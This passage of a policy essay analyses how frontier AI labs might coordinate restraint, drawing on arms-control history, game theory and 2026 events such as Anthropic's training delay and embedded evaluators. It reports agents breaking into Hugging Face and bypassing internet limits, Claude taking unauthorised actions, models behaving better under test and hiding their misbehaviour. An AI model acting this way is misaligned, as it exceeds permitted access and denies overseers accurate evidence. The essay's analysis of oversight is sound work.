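Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others upward "with more force", but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He concedes in a footnote that pulling others upward works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could then run its race to the top from second place or joint first. Whether Anthropic needs to lead depends on how much force it would lose in those positions,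 and Amodei gives no estimate. Still, a company that justifies its lead by the influence that lead brings has a particular duty to use that influence for mutual restraint.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments have argued for decades about who should act first on climate change. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, they accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country must help to protect the climate but developed countries should take the lead. Henry Shue defended such a division in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), arguing that those who contributed most to a problem and those most able to pay should bear more of the cost of solving it. These two reasons resemble the arguments that a leading AI developer should propose restraint first because of its contribution to the problem and its margin over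 competitors.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries but none for the rest, including China. The United States Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining such a treaty, and the United States never ratified it. About ten years later, China became the largest emitter, still without a target. An AI agreement that named the leading developers would go out of date much sooner, as Anthropic's rise in 2026 shows.

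The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a better precedent. It bound every country that joined but gave developing countries that used little of the harmful chemicals ten more years to comply. An AI rule could likewise bind every frontier developer and put the longest waiting period on whichever had the most capable model at the time. The extra burden would then pass automatically to any new leader, and companies further back would know what they would face if they took the lead.

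Until there is such a rule, the leader should propose specific terms without waiting to be asked, and they should be terms it would accept if it were in second place. It should also give up part of its lead to take a first step that others can see, though that step may be small if the lead is only a few weeks. When two companies are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly were, each has a duty to make a proposal even if the other has not.

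The other developers still have all five parts of the duty. They should answer a serious proposal by accepting it, suggesting changes or explaining what would persuade them to join. Altman did part of this when he promised within hours to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Zuckerberg gave reasons for rejecting a coordinated slowdown but offered no alternative that would bind Meta. If the leader proposes nothing, a follower that thinks the race is dangerous should make the first offer.

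## Unilateral steps and how rivals responded

A developer that takes a visible first step hopes its rivals will match it. During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out how enemies who barely trusted each other could take such steps. He set out his plan in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

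Osgood thought the arms race continued partly because each side saw everything the other did as hostile, even offers to negotiate. He thought one side could break this pattern by making a small, easily checked concession without waiting for a treaty. It should announce the concession beforehand, invite the other side to reciprocate, and carry it out on schedule even without a reply. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If it does nothing, the first side should keep making small concessions for a while. If it tries to take advantage, the first side should resist just firmly enough to stop it.

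Osgood's approach differs from giving up because no concession may take away a country's ability to defend itself. Osgood wanted the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. An AI developer would similarly have to keep its ability to speed up again, which means keeping its researchers and chips. A unilateral step is a restraint that one developer adopts without waiting for the others. A six-week delay can satisfy Osgood's rules, but a permanent end to training cannot.

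### What a rival can learn from a step

When an AI developer takes a unilateral step, its rivals have to decide whether the step shows real willingness to slow down. The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in 1973, when he asked what employers learn from a university degree. In his model, a degree can show that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn one. Economists call earning a degree for this purpose a costly signal.

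A developer can't show its rival that it intends to pace just by making a sacrifice. Suppose the sacrifice would persuade the rival to pace. A developer with the payoffs of the assurance game would then pace too and get 10 instead of the 4 it gets when both race, a gain of 6. A developer with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma would race as soon as the rival slowed down and get 12 instead of 4, a gain of 8. Either developer would give up 5 to persuade the rival, so the rival would learn nothing from a sacrifice of that size. Only the developer that planned to cheat would give up 7.

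Rivals can learn a developer's intentions from a unilateral step only if the step would be harder on a developer that intends to race. Delaying a training run meets this condition fairly well, because a developer that wants to slow down anyway loses little by it, while one that plans to race loses time it badly wants. The delay can therefore be worthwhile for the first developer but not for the second. A large gift to a safety charity would cost both the same, so it wouldn't help rivals tell them apart.

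A company can also make it harder to back out later, for instance by signing a contract or by making a promise so public that breaking it would be embarrassing. The political scientist James Fearon called this tying one's hands. How well it works depends on how severe the penalty for backing out is.

### Two halts to nuclear testing

On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed it and said he was halting production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on 20 June to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

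Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who had proposed a strategy much like Osgood's, described these events in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a partial test of the theory. The sequence fits the theory well, but there are other explanations. Khrushchev had already agreed to host test-ban talks, as Kennedy announced in the same speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and continued to test underground, so neither gave up much by stopping atmospheric tests. Kennedy's halt probably sped up an agreement that both leaders already wanted.

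Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. President Ronald Reagan's administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a burst of testing and that America needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the Americans carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

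Gorbachev's halt had some effect on other Americans. In the summer of 1986, he let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban. The House of Representatives voted that August to stop most American tests for a year, though it dropped the demand in October. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987.

American officials eventually came to trust Gorbachev, but Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that it took bigger concessions than a pause in nuclear tests to persuade them. In the missile treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A year later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut his army by half a million men. A government planning to attack Western Europe would hardly have made that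 cut, but it might well have paused its tests after completing the ones it needed.

### Models held back

AI developers have taken unilateral steps since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version because it considered the full model too dangerous to release. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes the decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. OpenAI lost little by holding the model back because it was not selling a product. In August, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy, which had taken about $50,000 of computing to train. The same month, Nvidia published the code for a model more than five times as large. OpenAI released the complete GPT-2 in November,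 after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Some researchers became more careful about releasing models, but OpenAI's example could not stop the technology from spreading, because two graduates could reproduce it. A similar step has a better chance of working with the models of 2026, because only a few companies can afford to train them.

In the spring of 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to have the first widely used chatbot, which would be a far greater sacrifice than OpenAI's in 2019. But Anthropic didn't announce the delay, as Osgood's rule about concessions required it to, so no rival could respond. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's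 leaders had rushed ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was preparing its own chatbot. If Anthropic had said publicly that it was holding Claude back, OpenAI might have felt less pressure.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out levels of danger that a model might reach and the safeguards each level would require. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic was trying to bind itself in advance, although it would face only embarrassment if it broke the promise.

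OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. All four borrowed the basic idea of linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, which suggests that Anthropic's policy influenced them. But the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and the Seoul commitments set a deadline of February 2025. Meta and xAI published only as that deadline arrived, so they were probably responding mainly to it.

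Publishing a framework became normal, but few rivals copied the most demanding part, a firm promise to stop. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic then withdrew its own commitment to stop training a model whenever the company lacked the required safeguards. In Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, it instead promised regular reports on risk, a public list of safety goals that it would try to meet, and outside review in some cases. It also separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

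Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that governments had acted more slowly than hoped, that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. The revised policy is closer to conditional cooperation, and its promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead matches the argument that a leader can give up some of its lead.

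Anthropic has kept changing its policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Both changes may have good scientific reasons, but a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's promises will notice that the company can rewrite them on its own. Osgood would probably have told Anthropic to promise less in 2023 and keep the promise, since a broken commitment makes the next one less believable.

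### The summer and autumn of 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to that incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

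Anthropic was also embarrassed when Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. It paused some training and told researchers who normally train new models to work on safeguards. It also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they could return only when their teams had met certain security standards. These reassignments had begun in April, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the measures both companies were taking but noted that neither was stopping.

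On 9 September, Axios published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Two days later came news that Sam Altman had discussed with his staff a voluntary pause, to be coordinated with rival laboratories. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve its customers.

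Amodei published his first essay the next day, with a unilateral commitment to embedded evaluators. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI also put off going public for the sake of safety, a step Anthropic did not match. Curry (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that the delay might give Anthropic more room for its own share sale, which went ahead in November. Google and Meta could not have taken the same step because their shares had been trading for years.

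Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, this time after an agent bypassed its limits on internet access. The agent had reached public chatbot services and caused a leak of users' images, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. OpenAI said in November that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

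Anthropic announced its largest set of steps on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes four:

- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) against theft and to improve its alignment.
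- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Some launches slipped as a result.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, including several of its most senior people, on top of the dozens it had already moved.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

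Amodei called the two-week waiting period an experiment that might grow longer. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) explains that safety research is exempt, so researchers can still use the new model during that period to study how to control it. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay of pretraining. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that he might extend that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

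### How much the steps cost

Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but Anthropic did not stop its smaller experiments, which can recover some of the lost time. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, he expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

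The shorter interruption has a larger effect because it comes after every major model and slows the process that is speeding up progress. 爱范儿 reports that a study by the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because it was using AI in its own research.

These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but if the six-week delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, the company can easily accept it, and the delay is weak evidence of its intentions. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. A third thought the transfer of researchers was a real sacrifice.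 The transfer is probably better evidence than the delay, because a company planning to sprint needs its best capability researchers and would lose more by moving them to other work than a company that wants to slow down.

### Did rivals follow because of the step?

The clearest case of one company copying another is Altman's promise to accept embedded evaluators. He made it within hours of Amodei's proposal for the same unusual measure, and he referred to that proposal. OpenAI had not previously offered to do this. It is hard to think of another explanation, although OpenAI would give up nothing until it carried out the promise.

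The evidence that Anthropic caused OpenAI to slow down is much weaker. OpenAI had paused training in August, several weeks before Amodei's essay. Huamani notes that OpenAI had also called for national safety rules days earlier. If either company was following the other at that point, it was as likely to be Anthropic as OpenAI. Both were most probably reacting to the same alarming behaviour by their models.

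The same caution applies to 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed shared limits the week before, so Amodei's essay may have affected the timing of OpenAI's proposal but hardly its content.

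OpenAI did not match the 14-day wait or the transfer of staff that day. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post did not specify the level of the first limit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Osgood recommended this kind of invitation, but a rival could accept it without changing its conduct. Anthropic's steps were specific enough to copy, but Amodei addressed them chiefly to lawmakers, to show what a statute could require.

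By early December, none of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers appears to have announced a delay like Anthropic's. Less than a week had passed, however, and a company that intended to respond might need longer to reorganise its research. On 29 November, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself, the process Anthropic had just decided to slow. Meta had delayed its Muse agent, but before any of this.

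Rivals have generally copied steps that demanded little of them, such as publishing a framework or promising to admit evaluators. They have slowed training mainly after incidents in their own laboratories. A developer should therefore not count on its example to produce a general slowdown, but it can reasonably expect rivals to adopt a specific practice that demands little of them.

### When a developer owes such a step

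A step can be worth taking even if rivals will probably ignore it. Suppose two developers are in the assurance game and both are racing, so each gets 4. One of them can take a small step that lowers its payoff by 0.2. If the step leads both to pace, they get 10 each, a gain of 6. The step is worth taking if it raises the chance of that outcome by more than one thirtieth, or about 3%. A leader that slowed down completely, and would get nothing if its rival raced on, had to be 40% sure of being followed. Only the increase in the chance counts, so a slowdown the rival would have made anyway doesn't help justify the step.

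The duty to take such steps is strongest when the developer gives up little relative to its lead and resources, rivals can see the step and match it on similar terms, and the developer can reverse it if others exploit it. Rivals could not see the step in the case of Claude in 2022, and a rival that sold its shares long ago cannot match a postponed share sale. The 14-day wait meets these conditions well, except that outsiders cannot easily tell when Anthropic has finished training a model or what its researchers then do with it.

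A developer may sometimes have to take a more expensive step because its own model is too dangerous to train or release. That duty comes from the danger, not from any hope that rivals will do the same, so it would hold even if no rival found out. OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped were mostly steps of this kind. A company deserves some credit for stopping after an accident, but its rivals learn less from that about whether it would slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

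### Handing ground to the careless

The main objection to unilateral steps is that careless developers will not match a delay and may use the time to catch up. OpenAI's postponed share sale gives this objection some support, since its closest competitor went ahead and raised money.

How much a developer loses by acting alone depends on the size of the step. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and only 60% if a rival does. On those figures, dropping out of the race would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. If a six-week delay made it 5 points more likely that a rival got there first, the expected loss would be 5% of those 20 points, or one point. Six weeks of extra safety work on the next model could plausibly raise the chance of a good outcome by more than that, even if nobody else slowed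 down.

Small delays can add up. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each six-week delay shortened that lead by the full six weeks, four delays that rivals didn't match would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. Osgood's plan allows for this, because a side should take larger steps only when the other responds, and stop if the other exploits them. A developer that took a few small steps and saw its rivals speed up could return to its former pace without breaking its word, provided it had said at the start that it might.

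Lifland proposes a much larger first step, taken by the whole United States instead of one company. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, they would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. This follows Osgood's logic, and the pause would be clearly visible and much harder to dismiss as a gesture. But the risk is closer to that of Gorbachev's moratorium, because China might use the pause to catch up.

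## Making one's own restraint verifiable to competitors

Rivals can see when a company postpones a product, but not whether it has also stopped training its next model. A developer that slowed down in secret would therefore look to them much like one that was still racing.

Under conditional cooperation, a developer may race if it has no assurance that its rivals will hold back. The same is true of its rivals, so each developer can remove part of the others' excuse for racing by making its own restraint verifiable. A developer that asks its rivals to slow down, but won't let anyone check whether it has done so itself, still gives them that excuse. If it sincerely wants mutual restraint and can bear the burden of inspection, it ought to allow it.

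Proof of a developer's restraint will not stop a rival that would race anyway. Stopping that rival takes a penalty, which also depends on inspection because nobody can punish a breach they haven't detected.

### How good the checks have to be

In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 10 if both pace and 4 if both race, while a lone racer gets 12 and a lone pacer gets 0. Suppose inspectors catch a racing developer with probability q, and the law takes 10 from any developer they catch. If its rival paces, a developer gets 10 from pacing and an average of 12 − 10q from racing, so it gains nothing by racing once q is at least 0.2. If its rival races, it gets 0 from pacing and an average of 4 − 10q from racing, so pacing is at least as good once q is at least 0.4.

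If the probability of detecting a violation is below 0.2, the law changes no developer's choice. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the developers are in an assurance game, in which mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 0.4, each developer does best by pacing, whatever its rival does. Inspectors who miss more than half of all violations can therefore be good enough if the penalty is heavy. With a penalty of 5, the two thresholds double to 0.4 and 0.8.

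False alarms also raise the detection rate needed to make mutual pacing stable. If inspectors wrongly penalise a pacing developer 15% of the time, they have to catch 35% of racers instead of 20%, because only the difference between the two rates deters racing.

Combining or repeating weak checks can make them more effective. Three independent methods that each have a 15% chance of exposing a violation have about a 39% chance together. If all three rely on the same company records, the figure may be little better than 15%. A monthly check with a 5% chance of catching a violator has a 23% chance of catching it within five months and a 40% chance within ten, but that is too slow if the violator needs only three months to gain a lead that competitors can't close.

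### What needs checking, and for whom

A developer that claims to be pacing may mean that it has not trained a certain model, has not used a model in certain ways internally, or has spent the time on safety. Anthropic made all three claims in November, when it postponed a training run, promised to keep new frontier models out of capabilities research for 14 days, and moved staff to safety work.

Each claim needs different evidence. Records of chip use could confirm the postponement, but they could hardly confirm the 14-day wait, because an AI agent uses chips in much the same way whether it is doing research or answering customers. Staff records would show that people had moved, but not whether their work made the models safer.

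Rivals mainly need to know, quickly, whether a developer is keeping to a limit. The American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 let each side check the other directly. For 13 years, American inspectors kept watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. AI companies could not easily copy this, since engineers inspecting a rival would learn how to build better models. They need an intermediary that sees the developer's confidential information and tells the others only whether the developer is keeping to the limit.

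A government can demand documents, keep them confidential and punish a breach, but in 2026 the American government relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). A wider voluntary framework followed in August, but officials kept it private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Such arrangements may reassure the officials involved, but they give little assurance to rivals or to the public, which bears the risk and has to rely on others' judgement of evidence it can't see.

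### Evaluators on the premises

Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any commitment to pacing. They are present while the company is building a model, unlike ordinary testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. And people who test only the model can't learn whether the company monitors its agents properly or what it does when one misbehaves.

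Amodei cites banking as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners permanently at the largest ones. They may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Supervisors also pay extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, and in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared these banks with otherwise similar ones. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, but grew as fast and earned as much as the others.

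Examiners can still miss a great deal. About 65 of them worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a trading desk in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important figures out of its reports and that the examiners had been slow to ask for them.

METR, the non-profit group that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, has none of the examiners' legal powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with such ties to a client might well have to withdraw from the work.

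Gyges is right that METR cannot give orders, but it can still publish findings that the company would rather keep private. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so in this respect METR is more useful to rivals and the public than a bank examiner.

### Audits, chips and employees

An outside auditor usually visits for a limited time and compares a company's practices with a standard, which works well enough for checking whether the company ran the safety tests it promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A suspicious rival would want assurance near the top of that scale, but early practice was near the bottom. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged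 that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Auditors can test a developer's systems as well as ask questions about them. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

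Accounting for computing power is like checking a factory's purchases of raw material. If a lab has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, together they can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the lab declares 5 × 10²⁵ for training and 3 × 10²⁵ for serving customers, about 2 × 10²⁵ is unaccounted for, which is roughly what outside researchers think it took to train GPT-4.

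An inspector also has to check that a training run is what the lab declared. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights while the lab keeps a record of the data and settings it used. The inspector would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. A lab that had trained something else would find it hard to fake snapshots and records that pass this test.

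In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks that states could use on one another. One consists of security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the other three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Some of the hardware has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Even perfect hardware would miss chips that inspectors didn't know about. And as labs find more efficient methods, an amount of computing that was once harmless can train a dangerous model.

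Incident reports show how safeguards perform in practice, but they cover only incidents the company has noticed and decided to count. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore report the fewest incidents. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, which would make the reports even less complete.

Employees see much of what inspectors miss. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who report catastrophic dangers, but breaking a voluntary pause may not count as such a danger. Companies can also silence employees by contract. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the terms. A developer that wants rivals to believe in its pause should tell its staff in writing that they may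 report any breach of it to an outside evaluator.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's most thorough assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI incidents, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount.

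The embedded arrangement started while this was going on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR was getting employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them remove confidential information.

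METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In August, Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

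METR has also disagreed with Anthropic more openly. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Each published judgement is evidence that METR was not only trying to please its host.

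However, the public could not check how METR reached its main result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to point out where the removals mattered.

Anthropic also cancelled one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A rival wondering whether Anthropic had really shifted its efforts towards safety would have wanted that figure more than almost any other. Anthropic understandably treats computing data as commercially sensitive, but it could have let METR report a rough range or just whether the share for safety had risen.

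Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would be sensible, because legislators could then read details that should be kept from rivals.

### Have the others matched it?

OpenAI has made its own restraint partly verifiable. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that would examine the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing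 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, by Transluce staff, of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

These investigations are valuable, but each has a fixed subject and end point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so outsiders will be able to judge how far to rely on its findings. They should learn something from the pilot about OpenAI's safety work, but little about whether the company keeps to a pause.

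Google, Meta and SpaceXAI appear to have admitted no embedded evaluators by early December. Google and Meta did, however, join Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. All six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

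### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

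The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The Soviet Union had been unlikely to be exposed and could veto any penalty, so it was in the position of a developer whose q is far below 0.2.

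Inspections might also have helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the American programme had gone underground. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the former American sites and found no such programme. Nixon's renunciation was genuine and far-reaching, but it failed to reassure the people running the Soviet programme. Perhaps the Soviet leaders would have cheated anyway, but an early invitation to visit those sites would have deprived them of an excuse.

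It is less clear that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had sweeping powers in Iraq and still took four years to make it admit to producing biological weapons. One of their best clues was that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. They found this through the same sort of accounting that an inspector would apply to an AI lab's chips.

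Insisting on inspections might also have prevented the convention, since the Soviet Union had long resisted them. Most members seem to have kept to the ban, so it was probably worth having. But a developer that accepts a similar promise from its rivals should slow down only by an amount that would still leave it in an acceptable position if one of them were lying.

### Secrets, security and who pays

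Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because visits might expose drug companies' trade secrets. AI developers have the same worry, since an evaluator who knows how a lab trains its models is a target for spies. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff discuss the most sensitive projects only by codename. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this danger by working on a company's own machines, behind its own security, but they then depend more on the company's goodwill.

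Money can corrupt an evaluator in less obvious ways. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

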